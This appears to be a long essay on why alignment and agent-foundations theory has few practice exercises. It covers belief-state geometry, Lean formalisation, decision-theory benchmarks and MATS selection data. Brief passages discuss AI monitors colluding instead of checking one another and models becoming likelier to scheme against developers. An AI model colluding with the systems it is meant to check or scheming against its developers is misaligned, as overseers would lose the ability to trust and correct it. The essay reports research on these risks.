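Hilbert asked for a mechanical procedure that could decide whether any statement of logic is provable. Only "mechanical procedure" was vague, so Turing knew that his definition had to be clear enough for someone to prove that no such procedure exists. Alonzo Church had reached the same result with a very different-looking definition, and Turing proved that the two definitions pick out the same functions.

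Turing's definition therefore passed two checks that required no experiment. It settled a question mathematicians already cared about, and it agreed with an independent definition. Definitions of agency have done less well so far, as the thermostat shows. If several researchers started from different ideas and reached provably equivalent definitions, a student could prove the equivalence as an exercise and learn something about whether the concept is natural.

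### Can the field have a paradigm?

Nobody knows whether agency will turn out to be like computation. Mateusz Bagiński, who also worked on the AFFINE seminar, suggested in the same discussion that studying it might be more like studying complex systems. Researchers in that field can prove some neat results, but they have to simulate or observe much of the behaviour, and they often find out what to explain by observing something surprising.

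Another commenter, Kaarel, thought it was a mistake to expect one final theory of agents. Kaarel described a broad field of "thinking-studies" that already includes Turing on computation, Gödel on logic and Darwin on evolution, and will keep growing new branches. Richard Ngo liked the description but preferred the name "the study of intelligent agency". Ngo once criticised people for reasoning about intelligence by analogy with physics, but now holds a view close to theirs. If Kaarel is right, students could learn from exercises in each branch, as they already do in logic, without waiting for a shared foundation.

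Fernand0's later series of posts, *Toward a paradigm for agent foundations*, takes a harder line. It defines a paradigm as a self-contained network of concepts and proofs. Numbers can support one because there is a lot to prove about them whatever people are counting, but houses can't, since very little is true of all houses just because they are houses. Fernand0 argues that agency must be like one or the other. Either it resembles numbers and the field doesn't need experiments to be sound, or it resembles houses and the field doesn't exist, in which case researchers should do their experiments under some other name. On this view, the popular compromise that agent foundations needs more "empirical grounding" is meaningless.

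This is a useful way to ask what the field is for, but it describes a finished theory better than an unfinished one. A researcher choosing between five definitions today doesn't know which of them would belong in the textbook. Observing real systems could suggest that two of them are a waste of time, even if the eventual proofs never mention those systems. Fernand0 accepts that experiments could help identify the parts worth pursuing, but places this work outside the field. A student learning to choose between definitions would need to practice it, whichever field it belongs to.

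### Philosophers disagree and still set homework

Disagreement doesn't prevent people from writing exercises, since philosophy has them despite its many disputes. One example is formal epistemology, which uses mathematics to study what people should believe and how strongly. Sarah Moss, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, has taught it with problem sets, even though its researchers disagree about basic questions and few experiments could settle what it is rational to believe.

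A typical problem in the subject might concern someone who is 60% confident that it will rain tomorrow and 60% confident that it won't. If they pay prices that match their confidence, they will spend $0.60 on a bet that pays $1 if it rains and another $0.60 on a bet that pays $1 if it doesn't. They will spend $1.20 in total and get back $1 whether or not it rains.

Some philosophers think that losing money is beside the point, because a belief should be accurate rather than profitable. They can set a different problem. Score each belief by the square of its distance from the truth, counting a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0, so that lower totals are better. Whatever the weather, this person scores

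(1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52

Someone who is 50% confident in each scores 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50, which is better in either case. Students can check both calculations even though philosophers still disagree about which one explains why the first person's beliefs are irrational.

They can even set problems whose answers they dispute. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and make her forget the first waking before the second. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? In 100 runs there would be about 50 wakings after heads and 100 after tails, which suggests one third. But Beauty knew beforehand that she would wake, so she seems to have learned nothing that should change her initial confidence of one half. A student can derive each answer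 from its assumptions and identify the step where the two sides disagree.

People can write derivation exercises even in a field with disagreements and few experiments. Nearly all formal epistemologists know probability theory and can state their disagreements in terms of it, which gives them a shared starting point. Theoretical alignment research uses the same mathematics, so it can have derivation exercises too. But philosophers have not agreed on whether Beauty should answer one half or one third in the Sleeping Beauty problem, so there is no answer key for that question.

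### What money has bought

The history of the Iliad Intensive supports the explanation about money and labour. Iliad's announcement set a 6 March application deadline for the April cohort, and Lang and colleagues published the materials in May. The materials drew on more work than those dates suggest, since some of the 20 or so contributors had probably been teaching their subjects for years and Iliad had already run a pilot research residency. But the exercises were written because somebody decided to run a course and recruited people to write it, not because of a discovery in those months.

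The 2025 learning theory course fits the same pattern. Its two organisers asked participants to attend every week and attempt every problem set, but they ran the course only once.

Writing exercises is becoming a job. Iliad has advertised for a researcher to contribute to its curriculum and a planned "Textbook from the Future", do original research, and mentor fellows. Its Director of Education is hiring for many other roles and intends to run double cohorts in London and the Bay Area every month in 2027, if funding and applicant numbers allow.

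The money has paid for much less practice at judgement, which isn't the main focus of any module in the April course. AFFINE also had a substantial budget, and its organisers chose talks, peer teaching and whiteboards. They may have preferred conversation, so their choice doesn't prove that better exercises couldn't be made, but it does suggest that a lack of funding wasn't the main obstacle.

### A theory that gained an experiment

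Computational mechanics is a mathematical theory of what an observer has to keep track of to predict a sequence as well as possible. Researchers developed it to study the limits of prediction in chaotic systems. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) used it to predict a pattern inside a neural network and then found the pattern. This made the theory the basis of an exercise that a student can run on a GPU.

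One of their examples is a machine that prints 0, then 1, then a random digit, and repeats. It has three hidden states, one for each kind of digit it might print next. An observer who starts reading in the middle gives each state a probability of one third. After every digit x, the observer updates those probabilities:

new belief in state j = Σ (old belief in state i) × P(print x and move to j | state i) / P(x)

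where the sum covers every state i, and P(x) is the probability the observer gave to seeing x.

Suppose the observer reads 0 and then 1. Working through the formula shows that the random digit must come next. If the observer instead reads 1 and then 0, the machine is equally likely to print its fixed 0 or its fixed 1 next. In both cases, the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the digit after that is certain to be 0 in the first case and has only a 25% chance of being 0 in the second. To keep predicting well, the observer has to remember which case they are in.

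These probabilities are called a belief state. With three hidden states, each belief state is a point in a triangle, and each corner represents certainty about the hidden state. A student can plot the belief state reached after every possible sequence of digits. For a process called Mess3, which prints three different symbols, the points form a fractal, a shape that contains smaller and smaller copies of itself.

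Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict the next symbol in sequences from Mess3. The network never saw the hidden states. At each position its final layer held 64 numbers, and the researchers looked for a simple rule to turn them into the correct belief state:

b ≈ Wa + c

Here a is the list of 64 numbers, b is the belief state, and W and c are the fixed values that give the best fit in a linear regression. A plot of the results showed the fractal.

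They ran three checks to rule out a coincidence. The fractal was absent at the start of training and emerged gradually. A rule fitted to 20% of the data worked about as well on the other 80%. When they shuffled the belief states, so that each set of 64 numbers was paired with the wrong one, the fitted points collapsed into the centre of the triangle.

The Mess3 fractal is not the best test of the theory, because the next-symbol probabilities in Mess3 contain the same information as the belief state. A network that tracked only those probabilities would produce the same fractal. So the researchers trained another network on a process that prints two random digits and then a third that depends on whether they match. This process has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next digit. Distances between points in the network closely matched distances between the true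 belief states, with an R² of 0.95 (1 would be a perfect fit), but matched distances between next-digit predictions much less well, with an R² of 0.31. The pattern appeared only when the researchers combined all the layers. This is consistent with the theory, since the last layer can discard information that isn't needed for the next prediction.

### From result to exercise

The experiment has most of the qualities that make the induction-head exercise easy to repeat. A student can calculate the right pattern before training anything, the network is tiny, and a mistake shows up in the plot. Two readers of an early write-up calculated the fractal themselves, noticed that the copies in their version didn't overlap as they should, and asked what had gone wrong. Another reader argued that the fractal was mostly an artefact of how the researchers had drawn it, but withdrew the objection after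 learning that a linear projection of the network's activity produced it directly. No comparable fact has settled the argument over complete preferences.

Others soon built on the work at a hackathon in June 2024. One entrant found the same geometry in recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time. Another chose a transformer's weights by hand so that it predicted the two-random-digits process perfectly without representing the belief states in this simple linear form. Good prediction therefore doesn't strictly require the geometry, which makes it interesting that networks learn it in training.

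By 2026 the exercise no longer required training a model. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested six openly available language models on long strings of letters from 40 hidden processes. After thousands of letters, the models predicted most of the processes well, and the researchers could read the belief states from the models' internal activity with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. Replacing the belief state in that activity with an unrelated one made the predictions much worse, which is evidence that the models use their belief states. The 2024 experiments hadn't tested whether they do.

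The fit is looser when the data look more like ordinary language. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) hid a variable with eight possible values in text and reached an R² of 0.49 at the best layer. Its estimate picked the correct value 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the approach to interacting agents, which brings it closer to the questions agent foundations researchers ask.

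This case fits the prediction about experiments. Shai and colleagues point out that researchers still don't agree on what counts as a "feature" of a neural network, but that didn't stop anyone from repeating the measurement. The theory already provided precise definitions and an exact formula for the answer, without which access to a GPU would have been no use. The students on Iliad's computational mechanics day now design their own processes, look at the evidence from transformers, and then form testable hypotheses about how the networks build the pattern and use it. It is still a matter of judgement whether a belief state is the right way to think about what a dangerous AI system knows.

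### Which explanation fits which exercise

Mathematics and programming teachers wrote plenty of background exercises long ago. Derivation exercises were scarce mostly because too few people were writing them. A formalism has to be stable enough to justify writing exercises about it, as the revisions to infra-Bayesianism show, but its users don't have to agree that it is right. Paid authors can then write the problems in months.

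Judgement exercises are scarce mainly because researchers have neither an agreed standard nor experiments that could replace one. Either would help, as agreed standards do in physics and experiments do in interpretability.

The idea that the skill is tacit is harder to assess. Altair opened the post by saying that its ideas were "not well-communicated" and asking readers for help with them. A researcher with tacit knowledge might write that, but so might one who was still confused. Tacit knowledge alone wouldn't explain the shortage. Kuhn thought that physicists' most important skill was tacit too, and that this was why students needed so many worked problems. In his example, Johnny learned to recognise swans without a definition because his father could tell him which birds were swans.

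Researchers could test whether they share a skill at judging alignment proposals that they can't easily explain. Ten experienced people could each read 20 old proposals and, without consulting one another, mark the assumption in each that is most likely to fail. If they mostly chose the same assumptions but struggled to say why, the skill would be real but tacit, and students could use their choices as an answer key. If they mostly disagreed, a student who apprenticed with one of them would be learning that person's taste.

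## Can proof checkers and AI models supply the missing answers?

A student with nobody to mark their proof can check it with a proof assistant such as Lean. They write the definitions, the theorem and the proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from what came before. For a derivation exercise, this is as good as any answer key, and it works even for theorems that nobody has proved before.

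The kernel can't check whether the definitions mean what their author intended. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, formalised von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem in Lean and added a definition of an AI system with aligned preferences. Li intended one of its conditions to make the system avoid catastrophes. For every lottery p that carries some chance of a catastrophe, there must be a lottery q that the system likes at least as much:

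q ≽ p

Suppose the system wants a catastrophe more than anything else. Its favourite lottery, p, makes a catastrophe certain, and the condition requires a lottery q that it likes at least as much. Because q can be p itself, the system passes, and so would any other system.

Requiring q to be strictly better wouldn't be enough. A system that scored a cure for cancer at 10, a catastrophe at 9 and an ordinary day at 0 would meet that requirement, because it prefers a guaranteed cure to any lottery that might bring a catastrophe. But it would choose a catastrophe over an ordinary day if those were its only options.

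A smaller slip affects the theorem itself. When an agent ranks Y strictly between X and Z, the continuity axiom requires that it prefer some mixture of X and Z to Y. Li's version also applies when Y ties with X. Let X and Y both be a certain $10, and let Z be nothing. The axiom requires that the agent prefer some gamble between $10 and nothing to a certain $10. But by the independence axiom, an agent that prefers $10 to nothing must prefer a certain $10 to any such gamble. The same contradiction arises for any two lotteries that an agent ranks differently, so only agents that are indifferent between all lotteries can satisfy all of Li's axioms. Lean can still accept the theorem, because it is true of those agents.

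Mistakes like this would make good exercises. A student could ask which agents satisfy the axioms, suspect that only agents indifferent to what happens do, and prove it in Lean. Lean's kernel would check the proof, and the student would only have to judge whether a theorem limited to such agents is what anyone wanted. A proof assistant can therefore mark part of a judgement exercise if the fault in the formalism has a consequence that is provable and obviously unwanted.

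Authors can also add unproved assumptions to a Lean file as axioms. Li does this with the claim that, under certain conditions, a reward model that fits people's choices has complete and transitive preferences. These assumptions are easier to catch than bad definitions, because Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem. *Axiom-Audited Trustworthy Formalization of Game-Theoretic Commitment in Lean* describes an automatic test that lists the axioms behind each of the 56 declarations in one project.

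### Programs that read each other's code

Part of agent foundations already exists in Lean. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies programs that can read each other's source code before they play the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The paper uses the logic of provability to design programs that can cooperate even when their code differs, and that never cooperate with a program that defects against them.

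*Proving Your Way to Cooperation* formalised nine programs of this kind, with proofs that people wrote by hand. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) went further and settled some open problems, including one about two programs called DupocBot and CupodBot. DupocBot defects unless it finds a proof, at most k symbols long, that its opponent will cooperate. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof, within the same limit, that its opponent will defect.

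The solution is short enough for a problem sheet. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns each program into the other and any valid proof into another valid proof of the same length. Suppose DupocBot finds a proof that CupodBot will cooperate, and therefore cooperates. The swapped proof shows that DupocBot will defect, which is a contradiction because everything the system proves is true. So DupocBot finds no such proof and defects. By the same symmetry, CupodBot finds no proof that DupocBot will defect, so it cooperates and gets the worst result in the game.

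The formalisation runs to about 159,000 lines and took about two months. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of it, while the researchers designed the definitions and decided what to prove. Lean's kernel checks the proofs, so readers don't have to trust the agents, but they do have to trust Lean, an existing library of logic and ten definitions. Some match-ups are still unresolved because they depend on an open question about how long certain proofs have to be. For these, the researchers proved what would follow from each possible answer.

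Duclaux and colleagues study these programs because AI systems meant to check one another might collude instead. Real systems will seldom see each other's full code, so the researchers also developed a version in which each program has only partial information about its opponent. Lean can check proofs about either version, but someone still has to judge whether either is a good description of two language models that work for the same company.

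### When a correct proof shows less

In June 2026, the best AI model in a test of research-level mathematics solved six or seven of ten problems (Howlett, 2026, *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*). Models have improved a lot since then. The organisers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now expect authors to submit AI-generated papers that solve important open problems the authors don't understand.

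Models this capable should solve most of the derivation exercises in alignment theory easily. A student stuck on Brouwer's theorem can ask a model for a hint instead of searching a comment thread, and can find out immediately which line of their proof is wrong. The model may make mistakes too, but it can translate the proof into Lean for the kernel to check. The student should then read the translated statement carefully, because a change as small as the one in Li's continuity axiom would make it a different theorem.

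The same help makes a correct answer weaker evidence of understanding. Someone who used a model in late 2026 to answer the application questions for the 2025 learning theory course would probably look like a strong candidate.

STOC faces this problem with researchers. It received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years, and its public list for 2027 has 1,665. In *Explaining the New Policies*, the organisers worry about talks by authors who can't answer basic questions about their own papers. They now limit each author to five submissions, publish every submission with its authors' names, and require a video. Everyone may use AI but should disclose how.

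STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require an author to appear on screen for 20 to 30 minutes and explain the problem, the main ideas and the hardest parts of the proof. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides but not to give the talk. Reviewers can reject a paper for a poor talk, whatever the paper's technical merits.

The organisers describe the rules as experiments. An author could rehearse an explanation they only half understand, and a reviewer watching a recording can't interrupt. But after a student presents the argument about DupocBot and CupodBot in person, a teacher might ask what happens if the two programs have different limits on proof length. A student who has understood will say that the argument no longer works, because the swap doesn't turn one program into the other. A few questions like this would show much of what the written answer used to show. But they need a teacher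 who knows the subject, and exercises with answer keys are useful partly because students can do them without a teacher.

### Sorting questions by whether they have answers

In 2024, the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published DTBench, a set of questions that separates derivation from judgement. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, it has 537 multiple-choice questions. Of these, 407 have objectively correct answers and test capability. The other 130 measure attitudes, such as which decision theory a model favours, and don't count towards the model's score. A second expert checked every answer, so a perfect solver should score close to 100%. Random guessing would score 40%.

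Many of the questions resemble Newcomb's problem. A player can take a closed box, or take both that box and an open one containing $1,000. A predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the player to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Suppose its predictions are 99% accurate. Evidential decision theory treats the player's choice as evidence about what is in the box, which gives

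closed box only: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

both boxes: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000

Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, because the predictor has already filled the closed box or left it empty, and in either case the player gets $1,000 more by taking both.

A capability question might ask how accurate the predictor has to be before evidential decision theory recommends taking one box, to which the answer is anything above 50.05%. An attitude question might ask which option you would take. Students could use the capability questions as a ready-made problem set.

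Oesterheld and colleagues found that models that did better on the capability questions were also more likely to favour taking one box. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic found a similar trend when it tested Claude Opus 4.7. The benchmark's developers have since reported a correlation of about 0.8 between capability and rejecting causal decision theory across all the models they tested. The correlation was 0.97 among Anthropic's models and 0.55 among OpenAI's.

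If more capable models increasingly agree on an answer, it may be right, or they may have learned the same opinion from the same text. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, a post about models from early 2026, reports agreement on Newcomb's problem and on the Sleeping Beauty problem, where philosophers still disagree. Models' answers can also change with the prompt or with training. In a later test of Newcomb's problem, Claude Fable took both boxes by default but only one when told to ignore philosophers' consensus. In one experiment, Kimi K2.6 became 3.4 times as likely to call causal decision theory correct after reinforcement learning.

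Kundu and colleagues tested models' behavior as well as their stated views. They had nine models play the prisoner's dilemma and told each model how similar it was to the other player. Six always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but stopped cooperating as the score rose further. Gemini and Claude responded to the score even when it was random noise, which gives little reason to expect the other player to make the same choice.

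Attitude questions are also hard to interpret. In one, an AI assistant notices that a programmer's training method will make an agent behave more as causal decision theory recommends, and the question is whether the assistant must warn the programmer. Claude Opus 4.7 said no all four times. The dataset counts this as the causal answer, but Cooper, who works on the benchmark, points out that the answer also depends on things other than which decision theory the model prefers. A model could favour evidential decision theory and still think the matter too minor to require a warning.

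### AI models as markers of arguments

A model that can't settle a dispute might still be able to grade arguments about it, as philosophy teachers do when they grade essays on their reasoning. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines three benchmarks of conceptual reasoning, one of which, LMCA, tests this ability. According to Epoch AI, LMCA contains 560 texts that each defend a position, 1,461 arguments against them, and 2,140 expert ratings of those arguments. The topics include decision theory, philosophy and AI safety. A model rates the same arguments, and its score is the correlation between its ratings and the experts'.

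That score leaves out some things a teacher would need to know. If an expert gave three arguments 2, 4 and 6 and a model gave them 4, 6 and 8, the correlation would be perfect, but the model would pass students whom the expert would fail. The experts may also disagree with one another. Every argument has at least one rating, so at most 679 of the 1,461 can have a second. More than half have only one expert's rating, and from that alone a teacher can't tell whether a model that disagrees has made a mistake or holds a view that another expert would share.

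Even so, the dataset could be useful for teaching. Students could rate the arguments, compare their ratings with the experts', and examine the largest differences. Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation that created the dataset, provides it only on request, which should make it harder for students to look up the ratings.

AFFINE's organisers doubt that AI will help as much with this kind of work. They expect models to keep improving fastest at coding, technical mathematics and other well-specified problems, because developers can check the answers and reward the right ones. They expect models to be much worse at finding the right question, so alignment research would come to depend on the few people who can find it. They also warn that people struggle to evaluate intellectual work they couldn't do themselves.

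The work on DupocBot is consistent with this, since AI agents wrote most of the proofs and people chose the definitions. But one team's division of work doesn't show that the agents would have chosen badly. williawa (2026), in *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning*, agrees that models are relatively weak at reasoning about problems where nobody can run an experiment or write a proof. williawa thinks this weakness is a large part of what makes current AI safe, and that removing it would make models more likely to scheme against their developers.

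The post that williawa was answering argues that developers should make models better at conceptual reasoning, because this would speed up safety research more than scheming. If they can, AFFINE's gap may not last. Developers can train models on expert ratings like those in LMCA even when nobody knows the right conclusion. The gap may also look larger than it is, because mathematicians can confirm a model's proof of an open conjecture, whereas a better definition of agency might go unrecognised for years. But a model trained on expert ratings might learn only what those experts like, and still score as well on the benchmark as one that learned to recognise good arguments.

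## Do exercises steer newcomers towards empirical research?

Newcomers have plenty of exercises for interpretability and very few for judging concepts, which could affect what they choose to study. Exercises let people practise alone and produce something to show, such as working code or a replicated result. Training programmes and employers choose people who have something to show, and those people then extend the kind of work they practised.

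No study has isolated the effect of exercises on what people go on to research. But there is evidence about most of the individual steps, much of it from MATS, a mentoring programme that has published detailed analyses of its applicants.

### From practice to proof

People can practise interpretability alone, like the self-taught student who found GPT-2's induction heads. Theory students can also practise proofs alone, but not judgement exercises, because those have no answer key.

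Practice in empirical work also easily produces evidence of skill. MATS advises applicants to attend bootcamps such as ARENA, practise coding challenges and publish what they find. Some of its mentors also set their own tests. Neel Nanda's applicants spend ten hours on a small interpretability project and present what they find, according to MATS's co-executive director Ryan Kidd in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast. Someone who has finished ARENA's notebooks and tried a variation of their own has already practised most of what this test requires.

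Theorists can also produce evidence of their ability. For its theory track, MATS looks for people who have shown, ideally in writing, that they can do hard formal work, and it gives less weight to academic background. A set of careful proofs would help an applicant, but someone who has spent three months rethinking what "agent" means may have nothing that a stranger could assess in an afternoon.

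### What gets people selected

For several years, MATS gave applicants a timed programming test called CodeSignal. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares the scores with acceptance and mentors' later ratings in three cohorts. A randomly chosen accepted applicant had a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one 71%, 70% and 78% of the time. (This figure is called the AUC, and 50% would be chance.) But among participants in the programme, the scores had almost no relation to mentors' ratings of their work, with correlations of −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02.

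Those correlations come from only 57 to 71 people per cohort, most of whom had already done fairly well on the test, which makes any relation harder to see. Even so, the result was similar in three cohorts, and the analysis supports dropping the test or giving it less weight. When the test counted towards admission, practising coding probably improved people's chances of getting in, whether or not it made them better researchers.

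MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* found that the number of kinds of AI safety activity applicants reported, such as courses and research programmes, barely predicted whether a mentor shortlisted them. Among the 2,203 people who applied for summer 2026, the AUC was 0.525, where 0.5 is chance. But this measure counts a month at ARENA the same as a few evenings in a reading group, so the result doesn't show that ARENA made no difference.

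A question closer to judgement did better. Applicants ranked several risks from AI, and MATS scored them on how closely their rankings matched a reference order. Mentors shortlisted 15.1% of the top fifth of scorers and 3.8% of the bottom fifth. This judgement exercise has an answer key, but the key is somebody's opinion about which risks matter most. MATS also tried a test of research taste, the ability to pick promising problems. According to MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?*, the better-performing half of that test raised the AUC by about 0.05 over the existing score, which could have been chance.

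Past research and references matter more than exercises. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* found that an applicant's publication record was the best single predictor of whether they would publish after the programme, at least in the two cohorts where reviewers had scored it. MATS (2026) found that, of all references, those from people at AI safety organisations best predicted who would make a shortlist. Solving exercises doesn't give students a publication record or a reference, though a course may introduce them to people who can help. MATS reports that in a survey of its alumni, which probably overrepresents the successful ones, 32 credited the programme with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their CV, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a mentor's reference.

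Exercises therefore seem to matter most at the start, when an applicant has no papers and no well-known referee. After that, applicants are judged largely on other evidence.

### What employers wanted in 2024

Employers' needs might explain the tilt towards empirical work even if exercises have no effect. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (yams, Jones and colleagues, 2024) reports on 31 anonymous interviews that MATS held with senior researchers, organisation leaders, funders and others. It sorts researchers into three types. Iterators run experiments quickly and use each result to choose the next. Connectors link theory with experiments and start new lines of research. Amplifiers know enough to do research but are most valuable as managers and communicators.

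| Where people work | Most wanted | Next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at large AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine learning engineers |
| Organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

The large companies had a backlog of experiments and wanted people who could work through it. Most small organisations had formed around one connector's idea and didn't need a second connector with a different one. Universities valued connectors more than the companies did, but they too wanted iterators most. When asked about hiring another "big ideas" person, one interviewee said there were already plenty whose ideas weren't very good.

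Connectors also seemed hard to train. Interviewees thought that people learn to reason about AI safety mainly by doing a lot of it in conversation with many different experts, who are busy and often hard to meet. This takes a long time and produces few visible results along the way. Potential is also hard to judge, and the most widely accepted method was for several experts to talk with a candidate over weeks. An iterator, by contrast, could become useful fairly soon, given a problem to solve and a supportive community. MATS decided to favour iterators in its selection, partly because they were easier to identify, train and place in jobs. For connectors, it planned to offer something more like a residency than a bootcamp.

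According to the post, MATS and similar programmes were also getting many applications from aspiring connectors, apparently more than employers wanted. If the lack of exercises were putting people off conceptual work, one would expect a shortage of applicants. yams and colleagues worried that many of these applicants were inexperienced and poorly equipped to refine their ideas, and better practice might have helped. So exercises may affect how many people become good at conceptual work more than how many want to do it.

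These interviews are limited evidence about agent foundations, because most connectors also run experiments. For theory that isn't tied to current AI methods, the post says only that there were few opportunities. One commenter thought that asking existing organisations how many connectors they needed was like asking a company how many chief executives it wanted. A good connector may start a new organisation, and job vacancies wouldn't show the demand for that.

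### What had changed by late 2025

In the last quarter of 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Employers still strongly preferred iterators, but most technical organisations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more routine experimental work. They also expected to need fewer junior people for technical tasks within two to five years. Senior engineers were already getting more out of AI tools than juniors, who tended to accept badly designed code without noticing.

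Employers had become extremely selective as well, because they had too few senior researchers to supervise new ones. They relied most on having worked with a candidate or on a recommendation from somebody they trusted, ahead of interviews and even publications. Research taste was perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to teach. Judgement exercises would train roughly this ability, but nobody knows how to mark them.

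MATS describes the report as a synthesis of impressions from interviews, and it hadn't formally checked how well its 2024 findings had held up. A few weeks later, Kidd gave The Cognitive Revolution a different forecast, saying that amplifiers would probably be the most wanted type within a year or two. Kidd also said that "no one is hiring" connectors, since the good ones are already well known and often lead their own organisations.

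### Where the researchers are

MATS's mix of research has changed a lot from year to year. In summer 2023, about a third of final projects involved evaluations or demonstrations and a fifth involved mechanistic interpretability. The following winter, 52% of presentations featured interpretability. For early 2025, MATS deliberately cut interpretability's share in favour of evaluations and research on overseeing and controlling AI systems. By January 2026, Kidd put the mix at 27% evaluations, 26% interpretability, 18% oversight and control, 12% agency, 10% governance and 9% security. The agency category includes agent foundations and research on cooperation between AI systems.

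These swings happened too fast for exercises to have caused them. MATS chooses its mentors with the help of a committee of 20 to 40 senior people, and newcomers can only join the projects those mentors offer.

Applicants' preferences before selection are more informative. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports these preferences for summer 2026, when people could choose as many tracks as they liked.

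| | Applicants | Shortlisted by a mentor | Received an offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2,203 | 189 | 126 |
| Ticked empirical research | 1,683 (76%) | 147 (78%) | 107 (85%) |
| Ticked theory | 687 (31%) | 75 (40%) | 36 (29%) |

Most of the tilt towards empirical research was there before MATS chose anyone. Mentors shortlisted a larger share of the people interested in theory than of those interested in empirical work, but the shortlisted theory applicants were less likely to get an offer. At least 167 people ticked both interests, and some of the 36 theory applicants who got offers may have got them for empirical projects. Selection didn't create the preference, but we can't tell from these figures where it came from, because the applicants knew what MATS was known for and many had already taken courses.

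Counts of the whole field also show more empirical than theoretical work. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* sorts a year of papers and posts by research agenda. It lists 10 for agent foundations and 44 for sparse coding, a single method in interpretability. Its sections total about 65 for all of theory, 183 for evaluations and 202 for interpretability, though a paper can appear more than once. The reviewers estimate that more than 500 people adjust models' behaviour after their initial training, and that 100 to 200 work on reverse engineering, another part of interpretability. For the eight theoretical agendas with a headcount, their estimates add up to between 14 and 73 people.

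The reviewers searched papers, forum posts and social media, filtered the results with a language model and checked them by hand. They spent about two hours on each agenda, and one organisation complained that the titles listed for its papers appeared to be made up. On their *Methodology* page, they acknowledge that they mostly captured work on problems that people can already write papers about. That would understate conceptual research, because somebody doing it might think for a year without publishing anything.

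A separate count from September 2025, based on organisations' websites, estimated that about 620 people work in technical AI safety, including roughly 120 in interpretability, 100 in evaluations and 8 in agent foundations. The method is crude because it puts each organisation in a single category (all 40 people listed for Anthropic count as interpretability researchers) and leaves out people who work on safety elsewhere. But even large errors wouldn't close the gap between agent foundations and the other two fields.

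The same list shows MIRI's technical research, which had about ten people in agent foundations, as having closed in 2024. Kidd's interviewer said MIRI now thinks there is too little time left for much research and that governments should go straight for a global treaty. More than half of the listed agent foundations researchers therefore dropped out of the count for a reason unrelated to exercises.

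### Work that is quick to assess

AFFINE's organisers have a related explanation. They argue that the field gives money and status to work that others can readily understand and assess, and that most training programmes expect results within months. In a field that hasn't settled its basic concepts, they think, the only reliable way to produce results that quickly is to adopt someone else's framing of the problem too early and work within it. Some newcomers who could do foundational research therefore end up working on more accessible but less important problems.

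AFFINE runs a seminar intended as an alternative, so it has a stake in this account, but much of what MATS reports supports it. In the 2024 interviews, funders said they had plenty of talented applicants and would rather see more proposals on a few established directions than many speculative new ones. MATS also asks fellows on its theory track for something concrete by the end of the programme, though it acknowledges that theory usually takes longer than experiments and that many fellows will need to continue afterwards. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that attending MATS is often not enough to get people a job if they finish without a strong piece of work.

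Funders may be less cautious now than they were in 2024. Kidd praised Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, for supporting a range of new research ideas, including a programme that takes long shots at understanding agency.

Better exercises should help if newcomers avoid conceptual work because they can't practise it. But if AFFINE is right that they avoid it because nobody will pay for two years of thinking, they would still need the money after finishing the exercises. Exercises could still help them get it. Good marks on difficult theory problems would give a funder something quick to assess, and the funder might then trust the student with a slower project.

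### Other reasons for the tilt

Research topics with clear feedback tend to have exercises because somebody already knows the answers. Clear feedback also makes it easier to publish results, get funding and hire people. Exercises and jobs would therefore be found in the same topics even if exercises didn't influence anyone's career. A topic's popularity can also lead to more exercises, because McDougall builds them from published results.

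Employer demand has the most evidence behind it. It came up in both sets of interviews, and large companies can pay high salaries to meet it. Kidd thought a junior software engineer joining a safety team at one of them might earn around $350,000 a year. Dovetail paid its first agent foundations fellows $25 an hour, which would come to about $50,000 over a full year. A fellowship and a permanent job aren't really comparable, but a newcomer choosing between the two routes would notice the difference in pay.

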